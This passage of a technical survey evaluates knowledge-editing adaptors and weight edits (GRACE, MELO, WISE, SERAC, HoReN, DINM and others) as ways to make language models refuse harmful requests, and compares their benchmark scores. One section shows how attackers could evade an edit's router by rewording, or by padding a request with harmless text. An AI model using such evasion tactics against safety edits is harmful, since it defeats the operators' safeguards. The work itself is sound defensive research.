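Storing corrections therefore takes little memory, but the number of entries depends heavily on how varied the edits are. GRACE needed 137 keys for 1,000 T5 edits, made from 200 questions in five wordings each. It needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits to biographies, where each target was a different sentence. Rizwan and colleagues counted 1,682 entries for 300 edits from CounterFact. The count can exceed the number of edits because GRACE needs several rewordings of an edit in the codebook to generalise well.

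A fixed refusal would give every harmful request the same label, which would remove one reason the number of entries grows. But GRACE merges edits only when their queries are close, so attacks with very different wording would still need their own entries. A merged edit also has no key of its own, so a later split can drop it.

The adaptor's largest safety weakness is that it leaves the harmful association intact in the weights, so a prompt that falls outside the radius of every stored key can still elicit it. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which proposes a weight-editing method, notes that the behaviour of memory-based editors on new inputs depends largely on how well those inputs match the stored entries.

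An edit to one answer also leaves the answers that depend on it uncorrected. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not update its answer about the second-to-last one. Similarly, a stored refusal to explain how to make a poison would not stop the model from naming the poison's last ingredient when asked separately.

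### Producing a whole refusal from one vector

In the court-document task, the stored value only has to make a classifier choose one of 11 topics. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" requires a sequence of words and then an end to the answer. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the wanted answer, the editor looks for the vector v that minimises

−log p(y₁ | x, v) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁, v) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂, v) − …

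GRACE applies the value at the last token of the prompt, so it acts most directly on the first word of the answer. It can influence later words only through attention in the layers above the adaptor, and those layers also attend to the rest of the attack prompt, which GRACE leaves unchanged. A stock refusal is easier to produce because a chat model that has written "I'm sorry, I can't" is already likely to finish the sentence, whereas a refusal that explains its reasons depends more on the value for its content.

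Hartvigsen and colleagues tested whether one vector can encode a whole sentence. They used 238 biographies written by GPT-3, with false sentences marked by annotators. For each false sentence, they edited GPT2-XL using the preceding text as the input and the matching Wikipedia sentence as the target. After 1,392 edits, the average perplexity of the target sentences had fallen from 132.7 to 7.14. The sentences that were already accurate, on which the researchers had first fine-tuned the model, started at 8.7.

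This is good evidence that the stored vectors carry information about whole sentences. But researchers compute perplexity by giving the model the correct preceding words at every step, whereas a model writing its own answer continues from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring single factual edits to LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using three sets of questions. The usual scoring gives the model the correct preceding part of the answer at each step and cuts the output to the length of the target. Under this scoring, GRACE succeeded on at least 98% of the edited prompts. When the models wrote freely and another language model judged the answers, GRACE succeeded on at most 3.6%. ROME's success rate also fell, to between 55% and 88%.

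The researchers found that GRACE's score fell mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then continued with false information. The equivalent failure in a safety edit would be a model that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway.

Part of the fall also came from text, such as task instructions, that the realistic test put before the question. This text changes the query at the last token. On Llama-3-8B, adding it alone lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with the usual scoring. In many of the failures, the adaptor may never have retrieved the value.

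Edits meant to produce refusals had similarly poor results. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer 40 factual questions with versions of "I don't know". They measured the share of the true answer's words that the output still contained, so a successful refusal should score close to zero. After GRACE edits, the scores were 65% on LLaMA2 and 93% on Mistral, compared with 8% and 26% after AlphaEdit. On 20 questions about invented contracts that the models had learned through fine-tuning, the score after GRACE edits was 100% on both models.

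A score of 100% suggests that the adaptor did not act on those prompts, since even a badly trained value would probably have changed some of the answers. This is stronger evidence that the lookup failed than that there is a limit on what one vector can express.

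## Deciding which prompts a stored correction applies to

An adaptor needs a router, a rule for deciding whether a new prompt falls within the scope of a stored edit. If the rule is too narrow, a user who rewords a harmful request gets the original model's answer. If it is too wide, the model also refuses innocent requests that share words with the harmful one, such as a customer's question about withdrawing cash. GRACE's rule, which uses a fixed initial radius, is usually too narrow. Other adaptors use different rules, but researchers have tested these almost entirely on factual edits.

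These adaptors include SERAC, PENME, MELO, WISE and HoReN. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attaches LoRA matrices to clusters of keys. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes its edits in a copy of an MLP matrix. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) adjusts each query before looking it up.

| Method | What the router examines | When an edit applies | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
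| SERAC | The text of the prompt and of each stored edit | A trained classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5 | A small second model that reads the edit and the prompt |
| MELO | A hidden state at one layer | It lies within the radius of the nearest cluster of keys | The original model plus LoRA matrices trained on those edits |
| WISE | The activations entering one MLP matrix | The original matrix and its edited copy give sufficiently different outputs | The model with the edited copy in place |
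| PENME | A hidden state after a trained projection | It lies within the nearest edit's own threshold | The stored answer, as text |
| HoReN | The direction of an averaged hidden state, moved slightly towards the stored keys | Its cosine similarity to the nearest key exceeds a threshold | The original model plus a stored vector |

### One radius, two kinds of failure

MELO works much like GRACE. Each batch of edits trains its own small block of the LoRA matrices. MELO groups similar keys into clusters, each with a centre and a radius, and finds the cluster nearest to the prompt's hidden state. If the hidden state lies within that radius, the model adds the block that belongs to the closest key, and otherwise it adds nothing. One block can hold a batch of 100 edits, so MELO made about 2,460 edits a minute on T5-small, compared with 48 for GRACE.

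Yu and colleagues tested T5-small on zsRE, a set of factual questions with several rewordings of each. The edited model scored 0.97 out of 1 on rewordings it had not seen. However, the researchers had used half of each question's rewordings as edits, so an unseen rewording probably had a key nearby.

Rizwan and colleagues tested MELO on GPT2-XL and found opposite failures on two datasets. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the answers to similar but irrelevant prompts all stayed the same, but only 2% of rewordings received the new answer. After 1,000 zsRE edits, all the rewordings received the new answer, but only 0.4% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. These tests used a software library's default settings, and tuning the radius for each dataset might have improved the results. However, a good radius is hard to guess in advance. Yu and colleagues set the initial radius to 1 for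 GPT2-XL, 10 for T5-large and 75 for T5-small.

Widening the radius also makes clusters with different answers collide more often. When Yu and colleagues increased it, the database had fewer clusters, but more edits were forgotten. Rizwan and colleagues found that, over 300 edits, the clustering rule that GRACE and MELO share shrank the radii of 268 entries and dropped 301 keys, some of which were rewordings of the same edit.

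### Lexical bias

A radius works only if rewordings lie closer to the key than unrelated prompts do. Rizwan and colleagues found that this often fails, which they attribute to lexical bias, the tendency of prompts with similar words to have similar hidden states even when their meanings differ. In one of their examples, the edited prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can lie closer to it than the rewording "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". No radius then works for that edit, because any radius that includes the rewording also includes the Portsmouth prompt.

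The researchers tested sets of three CounterFact prompts: an edit, a rewording of it and an irrelevant prompt with similar words. In the second layer, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the rewording was in 46% of cases for T5-small, 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2-7B. The share was generally higher in the middle layers. Even when the rewording is closer, the radius needed to include it and exclude the irrelevant prompt may differ between edits, so one radius may not suit them all.

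Shared words may not be the only cause of these figures, because the Portsmouth prompt also asks the same kind of question as the edit and so is similar to it in meaning. The researchers also averaged all the token vectors for models without a dedicated sentence vector, whereas GRACE uses the last token's. Whatever the cause, the practical problem is that "How do I hack a cash machine?" may lie closer to "How do I use a cash machine?" than to a request for a way to make an ATM pay out without a card.

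Lexical bias also affects how locality scores should be interpreted. In CounterFact, unrelated prompts share about as many words with the edit as rewordings do (0.29 and 0.31 on an overlap score from 0 to 1). In zsRE, the scores are 0.08 for unrelated prompts and 0.32 for rewordings, so a router can do well by relying on word overlap alone.

### PENME trains the distance

PENME passes the hidden state through a small two-layer network, the projection, before measuring any distances. Let d be the distance between the projected vectors of an edit and another prompt. Training minimises

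½d² if the prompt is a rewording,
½ max(0, m − d)² if it is irrelevant or belongs to a different edit.

The first term pulls rewordings towards the edit. The second pushes other prompts away from it, but has no effect on those already at least m away. Each edit's threshold is the distance to its farthest training rewording plus a small margin.

The projection nearly eliminated cases in which an irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than a rewording was. On test prompts, their share fell to 6.4% for T5-small, 2.8% for GPT2-XL and zero for Llama-2-7B. Even for Llama-2-7B, however, no single distance threshold would have separated all the rewordings from the irrelevant prompts, because the farthest test rewording was 1.59 from its edit and the nearest irrelevant prompt was only 0.62 from its own.

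Training the projection requires rewordings and irrelevant prompts for each edit, some of which Rizwan and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. An operator who corrects errors as they appear would not have these examples in advance. The researchers also trained a projection on 2,000 other CounterFact edits, froze it, and added new edits one at a time. On Llama-2-7B, generalisation on CounterFact fell from 90.6% to 81.8%, but locality did not fall. On zsRE, generalisation fell from 96.6% to 79.2% and locality from 98.7% to 71.6%. The projection transferred only partly from one set of short factual prompts to another, and attack prompts differ from both sets far more than the two sets differ from each other.

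### SERAC reads the text

SERAC's router works on the text instead of the edited model's activations. A classifier estimates, for every stored edit, the probability that the prompt falls within its scope. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small second model receives the corresponding edit with the prompt and writes the answer. Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on prompts labelled as in or out of scope.

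The version of the classifier that needs less computation turns the edit and the prompt into one vector each and treats −d², where d is the distance between them, as the logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.5 then corresponds to a distance of √(ln 2), or about 0.83, so this classifier also uses a fixed radius, but in a space trained for the task. The version that needs more computation reads the two texts together. It helps most where small differences matter, such as between 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths. In a fact-checking test with ten edits to BERT-base, a small language model, it reduced the share of out-of-scope answers that changed from 24.7% to 7.4% and raised success on in-scope claims from 79.2% to 83.1%.

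Most of the remaining errors came from hard cases. On questions put to T5-large (770 million parameters), the classifier recognised 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of in-scope questions that required some reasoning. It correctly rejected 96.7% of out-of-scope questions that resembled an edit, but only 70.6% of the equivalent claims in fact-checking.

A false match is damaging in SERAC because the second model then answers instead of the original model. On out-of-scope questions, the second model's answers were correct at most 12% of the time. If it only had to refuse, it would need little knowledge, but every false match would cause an unnecessary refusal.

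The edits that changed a chat model's attitudes, for example towards vaccines, are closer to behaviour editing. SERAC scored 0.991 out of 1 on the edited topics and had no measurable effect on others. But this was an easy test for the router, because the in-scope prompts named the topic outright and the out-of-scope prompts were about entirely different topics.

*UniAdapt* gives two general reasons for routing on vectors computed from whole sentences. There is no firm evidence that the activations at any one layer capture a prompt's full meaning, and a text-based router does not depend on the model being edited. Mitchell and colleagues confirmed the second point for SERAC, which gave nearly the same results on T5 models of different sizes without retraining.

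### WISE measures how much the edit would change

WISE copies the second matrix W of one MLP layer and makes all its edits in the copy, W′. For a prompt x, let a be the vector that enters the matrix. The router computes

Δ(x) = ‖(W′ − W)a‖

which is the size of the difference that the edits would make to the layer's output. If Δ exceeds a threshold, the model uses the copy, and otherwise the original. Before the first edit the two matrices are identical, so every prompt scores zero.

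Each edit trains the copy on the wanted answer and penalises it when an unrelated prompt scores above α, when the edited prompt scores below β, or when the gap between the two scores is less than γ. Fang, Xie and Ran set these thresholds to 5, 20 and 10 when they tested WISE, so an edited prompt should score at least 20 and an unrelated one at most 5.

The threshold is the lowest score that any edit has reached so far. If one difficult edit reaches only 8, the threshold falls to 8 for every prompt, and a harmless prompt that scores 9 goes to the edited copy. This mistake may be less harmful than a false match in SERAC, because the copy starts with all the original model's knowledge, but a copy trained mainly on refusals might still refuse the harmless prompt.

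Wang, Li and colleagues limit interference between edits by splitting the edits into groups. For each group, they train a random subset of the copy's weights, and then they merge the results. If each subset contains a fifth of the weights, any two subsets share about 4% of all the copy's weights.

On LLaMA-2-7B, WISE scored 98 out of 100 on the edited prompt and 92 on its rewordings after a single zsRE edit. After 1,000 edits, the scores were 77 and 72. Both fell by similar amounts, so most of the failures after 1,000 edits are lost edits rather than rewordings that the router missed. In the same test, GRACE kept most of its edits but rarely applied them to rewordings, scoring 93 on the edited prompts and 8 on rewordings after 1,000 edits.

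### HoReN moves the query

HoReN keeps GRACE's codebook but compares only the directions of vectors. It averages the hidden states over the later part of the prompt, usually the last 60% of tokens, and scales the average to length 1 to form a query. It then refines the query using a method from Hopfield networks, which are associative memories that recover stored patterns from distorted versions.

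1. HoReN measures how similar q is to every key and converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the most similar keys.
2. It averages the keys using these weights and scales the average to length 1.
3. It replaces q with nine parts of q and one part of that average, again scaled to length 1.

The nearest key then applies if its cosine similarity to q is above the threshold, which is 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Suppose a rewording has a similarity of 0.82 to the right key, and nearly all the weight falls on that key. The refinement raises the similarity to 0.852, just above the threshold. A rewording that starts at 0.80 reaches only 0.835, so the key does not apply.

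An unrelated prompt that is about equally similar to many keys should hardly move towards any of them. But an innocent prompt that closely resembles a single harmful request would move towards that request's key, just as a rewording of the request would. HoReN refines each prompt only once because repeating the step would eventually draw even unrelated prompts to the stored keys.

Fang, Xie and Ran tested the parts separately with 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B. GRACE's lookup scored 7 out of 100 on rewordings. Comparing directions alone raised this to 33, and adding the refinement raised it to 93, while locality stayed at 99 or above. Such a large gain from a small adjustment suggests that many rewordings lay just outside the threshold. The researchers held the threshold fixed in this comparison, so a slightly lower one might have recovered many of the same rewordings without the refinement.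 In the example above, lowering it from 0.85 to about 0.82 would have the same effect as the refinement.

The lookup slows the model down. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, a query took about 100 milliseconds with HoReN or GRACE and 30 with WISE.

### How the scores compare

Rizwan and colleagues produced the scores for PENME, SERAC and MELO in the table. Fang, Xie and Ran produced the scores for HoReN and for WISE on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The scores for WISE on LLaMA-2-7B come from the WISE paper. All the edits are factual, and scores are out of 100.

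| Method and model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PENME, Llama-2-7B | 2,000 CounterFact | 100 | 90.6 | 86.9 |
| SERAC, Llama-2-7B | 2,000 CounterFact | 99.2 | 65.1 | 37.2 |
| MELO, GPT2-XL | 2,000 CounterFact | 100 | 2.0 | 100 |
| PENME, Llama-2-7B | 1,000 zsRE | 100 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| SERAC, Llama-2-7B | 1,000 zsRE | 100 | 35.7 | 11.4 |
| MELO, GPT2-XL | 1,000 zsRE | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
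| WISE, LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 zsRE | 77 | 72 | 100 |
| WISE, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,000 zsRE | 62 | 59 | 99 |
| HoReN, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,000 zsRE | 99 | 93 | 99 |
| HoReN, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,000 WikiBigEdit | 98.7 | 75.3 | 65.4 |

PENME's scores are not directly comparable with the others, because they count correct lookups instead of generated answers. Its perfect efficacy is almost guaranteed, since an edited prompt is at distance zero from its own key. HoReN's scores are based on generated text, but only up to the length of the target answer, which can hide errors after that point, as it did for GRACE.

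HoReN's result on WikiBigEdit is more informative than its result on zsRE because WikiBigEdit tests locality with prompts that share subjects with the edited facts. Locality fell from 99 to 65.4 on WikiBigEdit, and Fang, Xie and Ran attribute the weaker scores to the less regular structure of its prompts. WISE's near-perfect locality also comes from zsRE, where the unrelated questions are easy to recognise.

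SERAC did far worse here than with ten edits in its original tests. One possible reason is that an unrelated prompt must match none of the stored edits to be left unaffected. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of a false match, independently of the others, 86% of unrelated prompts would match at least one of 2,000 edits. The same problem affects any codebook as it grows, unless its edits cover a small and distinct part of the space.

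### When users reword on purpose

The rewordings in these tests came from fixed templates, existing datasets, ChatGPT, and automatic translation into another language and back. They were meant to preserve a question's meaning, and none was written to get past a router. Someone attacking a chatbot would write prompts for that purpose and could try again after every failure.

Suppose a router catches 93% of rewordings, in line with HoReN's score on zsRE. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten rewordings would have a 52% chance of finding at least one that the router misses. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns which wordings fail can probably do better than one who picks them at random. When the router misses a prompt, the stored correction adds no protection, though the original model may still refuse.

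Attack prompts can also change the query without changing the request, as ordinary task instructions did in the tests of GRACE. HoReN averages over the last 60% of tokens, which should make it less sensitive to the final wording than a method that uses a single token. But an attacker could put the request first and add a longer harmless text after it, so that the average covers only the harmless tokens. Those tokens still carry some information about the request through attention, but only a test could show whether it is enough to match the stored correction.

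A safety edit has to cover harmful requests with different meanings as well as rewordings of a single request. PENME's training would push harmful requests with different meanings apart if they were similar enough to be confused, which makes sense for facts because each fact needs its own answer. *UniAdapt* trains its router to separate edits for the same reason, after finding many cases where a prompt scored closer to the wrong edit than the right one. If every harmful request gets the same fixed refusal, retrieving the wrong harmful edit does no damage, and the router only has to separate harmful requests from innocent ones.

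An operator could train SERAC's classifier to recognise harmful requests inside many different attack prompts. Those prompts would be the in-scope examples, and the out-of-scope examples would be innocent requests that use the same words, such as "How do I report a hacked cash machine?" The classifier would then work much like an ordinary filter for harmful requests, and its protection would depend more on its training examples than on the stored edits. If attackers found a style of request that those examples did not cover, the operator might have to retrain the classifier, which takes longer than adding one entry to a codebook.

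## Weight edits and adaptors tested on the same tasks

Most of the scores so far come from papers that introduce a method, each with its own data and settings. Other studies have tested weight edits and adaptors on the same models with the same edits. Those described here cover wrong facts, refusals to answer factual questions, and moral choices, and none uses attack prompts. Dong and colleagues re-tested safety edits on six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but covered only two weight edits, DINM and FT-M, partly to save computing time.

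### Correcting real mistakes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, compared seven editing techniques on mistakes that models had made. Common editing datasets include questions whether or not the model already answers them correctly. In three of these datasets, Llama2-7B gave correct answers to between 37% and 61% of the questions before any edit, so a high score after editing partly reflects what the model already knew. For their own test, HalluEditBench, the researchers turned facts from Wikidata into questions and kept only those that a model got wrong. They sampled about 2,000 of these for each of three chat models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

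The techniques were ROME, MEMIT, FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, GRACE, and in-context editing, which leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Measure | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The question that the model had got wrong | GRACE did best, followed by in-context editing, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L |
| Generalisation | Rewordings, and yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Only in-context editing clearly helped; GRACE scored below the unedited model on every type |
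| Portability | Questions that need two to six steps of reasoning from the edited fact | In-context editing helped slightly; the others mostly scored below the unedited model |
| Locality | A different question about the same subject | FT-M kept about 80% of answers on Mistral and in-context editing about 60% on Llama3; the other five kept under 40% on both models |
| Robustness | Up to ten follow-up messages disputing the answer | ROME and MEMIT held steady on Llama3 and Mistral; GRACE and in-context editing often gave way |

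FT-M scored almost 100% on the three older datasets, but only about 60% on the real mistakes of Llama2 and Mistral.

GRACE's results are odd for an adaptor, because it can score below the unedited model only if it changes the model's answers to these questions and makes them wrong. On Llama2, it also changed more answers to other questions about the same subject than any other technique. In the tests by Rizwan and colleagues, by contrast, GRACE almost never applied its edits to rewordings. Differences in settings or software may explain this.

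The robustness result matters for safety because users often argue with a refusal. Each new message changes the token from which GRACE takes its query, so the lookup may fail and the user may get the original model's response.

These results are partly out of date. HalluEditBench did not cover AlphaEdit or WISE, and GRACE has since dropped from first place to last under stricter scoring.

### Letting the model finish its answer

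In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues tested single edits on questions that each model had answered wrongly. They drew the questions from three standard question-answering datasets and called the collection QAEdit.

In the usual scoring, the model is given the question alone and predicts each token of the answer from the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing). Each matching token earns credit, up to the target's length. In the realistic scoring, the model is given an instruction before the question and writes freely, and another language model judges the answer. GRACE nearly always failed the realistic scoring. The table gives the percentage of successful edits.

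| Method | Usual scoring, range over the models | Realistic, Llama2-7B-Chat | Realistic, Mistral-7B | Realistic, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| MEND | 90–94 | 33.3 | 54.4 | not tested |
| ROME | 85–99 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 85–97 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98–100 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| WISE | 91–100 | 21.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 |

Under the usual scoring, the two adaptors, WISE and GRACE, look as good as or better than the weight edits. Under realistic scoring, WISE succeeded on at most 22% of the questions and GRACE on at most 2%, while every weight edit except MEND on Llama2 succeeded on more than half.

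Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the scoring at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama3-8B. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| An instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
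| A judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The answer ends where the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing explains only part of the gap. For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came from letting the answer run to its natural end. One edited model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Others added irrelevant or false text. The instruction before the question helps models stop. Without that instruction, FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2% when the researchers removed the length limit.

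Several comparisons described earlier are exposed to these problems:

- The WISE paper's own scores on LLaMA-2-7B are the most exposed, since Yang and colleagues cite that paper as an example of the usual procedure.
- HoReN's scores stop at the length of the target, which omits the most costly step in the table.
- The CounterFact scores for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compare the probabilities of two answers and, like PENME's lookup counts, do not show what the model would write.
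- Safety tests such as SafeEdit avoid teacher forcing, because a classifier reads answers that the model has written.

GRACE's first place in HalluEditBench may also depend on where the benchmark ends each answer, which its main text does not specify. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B only the question and let it write freely, GRACE succeeded in 99.2% of cases with the answer cut to the target's length and in 30.1% without the cut.

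Later comparisons have adopted free generation, in which models write their own answers. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, under this test, all the methods that modify parameters fell well short of their published single-edit scores. They also did worse than SCR, a simple baseline that keeps the facts outside the model and supplies them in the prompt. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* extends this kind of test to newer models, including a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It classes WISE as a parameter-modifying method and only GRACE and SCR as external memories, so a general conclusion about "parameter-modifying" methods may cover an adaptor too.

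### Editing facts to a refusal

In *Editing as Unlearning*, where GRACE mostly failed to replace factual answers with "I don't know", Li and colleagues compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the model away from the true answers.
- Gradient difference does the same while also training on facts that the model should keep.
- KL minimisation uses gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on the facts to keep.
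- DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

The 40 pretrained facts to forget came from 217 questions about the real world. The 20 newly taught facts came from 400 questions about invented contracts, and fine-tuning had taught the models to reproduce all the answers.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of the true answer's words that still appeared in the model's answers. The first number is for the questions to forget and should be low. The second is for the questions to keep and should be high.

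| Method | Pretrained, LLaMA2-7B | Pretrained, Mistral-7B | Newly taught, LLaMA2-7B | Newly taught, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (all questions) | 82 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 69 | 27 / 76 |
| Gradient difference | 30 / 62 | 0 / 52 | 25 / 80 | 22 / 76 |
| KL minimisation | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82 / 98 | 8 / 34 |
| DPO | 36 / 45 | 3 / 43 | 18 / 86 | 0 / 6 |
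| ROME | 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| MEMIT | 2 / 1 | no result | 0 / 0 | no result |
| AlphaEdit | 8 / 69 | 26 / 66 | 5 / 25 | 5 / 12 |
| GRACE | 65 / 82 | 93 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| WISE | 28 / 76 | 5 / 13 | 68 / 94 | 5 / 36 |

On pretrained facts, ROME and MEMIT removed the answers by breaking the model, which also lost the facts it should have kept. GRACE left most of the answers in place.

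Li and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit and WISE outperform all the unlearning methods on pretrained knowledge, but their results support this only for LLaMA2. On that model, the gap between kept and forgotten facts was 61 points for AlphaEdit, 48 for WISE and 32 for gradient difference. On Mistral, it was 52 points for gradient difference, 40 for AlphaEdit and 8 for WISE. Zexi Li, the first author, also helped to develop WISE.

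On newly taught facts, unlearning did better on both models. DPO had the widest gap on LLaMA2, at 68 points, and gradient difference had the widest on Mistral, at 54. AlphaEdit removed the contract facts but damaged most of the others as well. Li and colleagues suggest that models store knowledge from pretraining and fine-tuning differently, and that editing is better suited to knowledge from pretraining. The data may also play a part, because questions about two types of contract probably resemble each other more than general-knowledge questions do, so an edit to one would more easily affect the rest. The results on newly taught facts are more relevant to a company that has fine-tuned a chatbot on its own customer records.

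The researchers also tested LLaMA2 on reworded versions of the 40 pretrained questions. AlphaEdit's score rose from 8% to 14% and WISE's from 28% to 46%, so rewording brought back more of the removed answers with WISE than with AlphaEdit.

Cutting answers short affects these scores less, provided that they cover the whole output. If a model refuses and then gives the answer, the true words still count against it. But the scores can't be used to distinguish a refusal from nonsense. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, LLaMA2 edited with AlphaEdit output "204 years ago", which contains none of the true answer. Twenty people rated the trustworthiness of the outputs on a scale from 1 to 5. WISE received about 3, DPO 2.6 and AlphaEdit about 2. The best weight edit therefore hid the facts more reliably than the adaptor but gave worse refusals.

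Both methods generalised better when the model wrote a refusal tailored to each question before it was edited, and AlphaEdit's ratings also rose slightly. *EVA* found that detailed refusals made an edit less resistant to attacks, but it used a different editing formula and a much harder test.

Several questions can be combined into one edit when they share the same refusal. Li and colleagues joined the questions for 80 facts in groups of five, so ROME and MEMIT needed only 16 edits on LLaMA2. The gap between kept and forgotten facts reached 62 points for ROME and 63 for MEMIT, compared with 64 for AlphaEdit and 60 for gradient difference. The failures of ROME and MEMIT in the main comparison were therefore due in large part to the number of edits. Attack prompts would be harder to join because each is several sentences long, and the researchers found that long combined prompts work less well.

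All these results describe what a model outputs. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, call this level of success "behavioural suppression". They conclude that none of the method families they review, including localised editing, leaves a model equivalent to one that never saw the data.

### Steering ethical choices

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to editing behaviour. Its test, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets. Some edits change what the model says it would do. For example, the researchers ask the model how it would discuss contributions to a group project, and edit it to answer that it would credit its teammates. Other edits change the model's judgement of an action someone has already taken.

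When models were edited towards good conduct, ROME and FT-M changed the answers to the edited scenarios more reliably than in-context editing did. In HalluEditBench, by contrast, in-context editing was better than both at correcting facts. The main experiments used nine open models. Proprietary models could be tested only with in-context editing, since the other methods need access to the weights.

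The study includes GRACE only in additional experiments, alongside MEMIT and LoRA, and describes the three as generally comparable in effectiveness. This is hard to square with GRACE's near-zero scores in free question answering, but the tasks differ. The additional experiments test edits on the edited scenarios, so GRACE does not need to generalise to new ones. Some questions also ask only for the letter A or B. Teacher forcing cannot inflate scores on one-letter answers, because there are no earlier answer tokens to supply. Scores on open questions with longer answers are easier to inflate, especially if the scoring ignores any text generated after the target.

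Huang and colleagues also found that a single edit could shift a model's moral answers across many other scenarios, and that ROME and FT-M again had more effect than in-context editing. The labels were balanced between good and bad actions, so a model could not score well by giving the same verdict every time. The broad effect may be useful to an operator who wants one edit to cover a whole class of harmful requests, but it counts as a failure of locality if the edit was meant for one scenario. The study tested only text, so a better answer about a dilemma does not show that an agent would act better when it can use tools or spend money.

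The measured side effects were small. On Llama3-8B, edits towards good conduct lowered accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 62.2% to 61.0% with ROME and 61.4% with FT-M. Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems stayed above 99%. That is surprisingly high for a model of this size told to give only a number, so the test may have been too lenient to detect damage. The same techniques can steer a model towards harmful conduct, so there is reason to control who may edit it.

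### Use in released models

No developer is known to have publicly reported using knowledge editing as a safety measure in a released model. Developers of leading closed models generally describe a combination of safety training, content classifiers and acceptable-use rules.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, lists training on demonstrations of correct refusals, a fixed reminder of the safety policy before each conversation, and input filters. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists safety training and a system prompt that further reduces many undesirable behaviours. A model card need not list every step of training, so a card that doesn't mention editing is only weak evidence that the developer has not tried it.

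Some of these measures do a similar job to editing methods. A fixed reminder of the safety policy resembles in-context editing and DINM's suffix, and an input filter resembles an adaptor's router.

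## Side effects and false signs of success

A safety classifier marks any answer without harmful content as safe, even if it makes no sense. DINM's high scores on SafeEdit come from such a classifier. In February 2026, Dong and colleagues re-tested DINM and FT-M on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B, using only edits that targeted unsafe behaviour. They counted repetitive answers as well as unsafe ones.

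### Broken answers that pass as safe

Dong and colleagues use "pseudo-detoxification" for output that scores as safe only because it has become repetitive or meaningless, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car."

A detector written to find broken answers flags an answer if a single token dominates it, repeated phrases fill most of it, or it ends in a loop. The detector catches only extreme repetition, so fluent nonsense still counts as a success and the true number of broken answers may be higher.

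The researchers first applied DINM at a strong setting, using 50 attacks from SafeEdit, ten training steps and a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced little except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition, and it too began to repeat itself when they edited it with FT-M.

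They then varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and the number of steps from 1 to 15. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers and more repetitive ones. On Mistral-7B, high learning rates removed nearly all the unsafe answers but made the text highly repetitive. At low rates, unsafe answers became rarer with each step while repetition rose, but the improvement levelled off before the model was safe.

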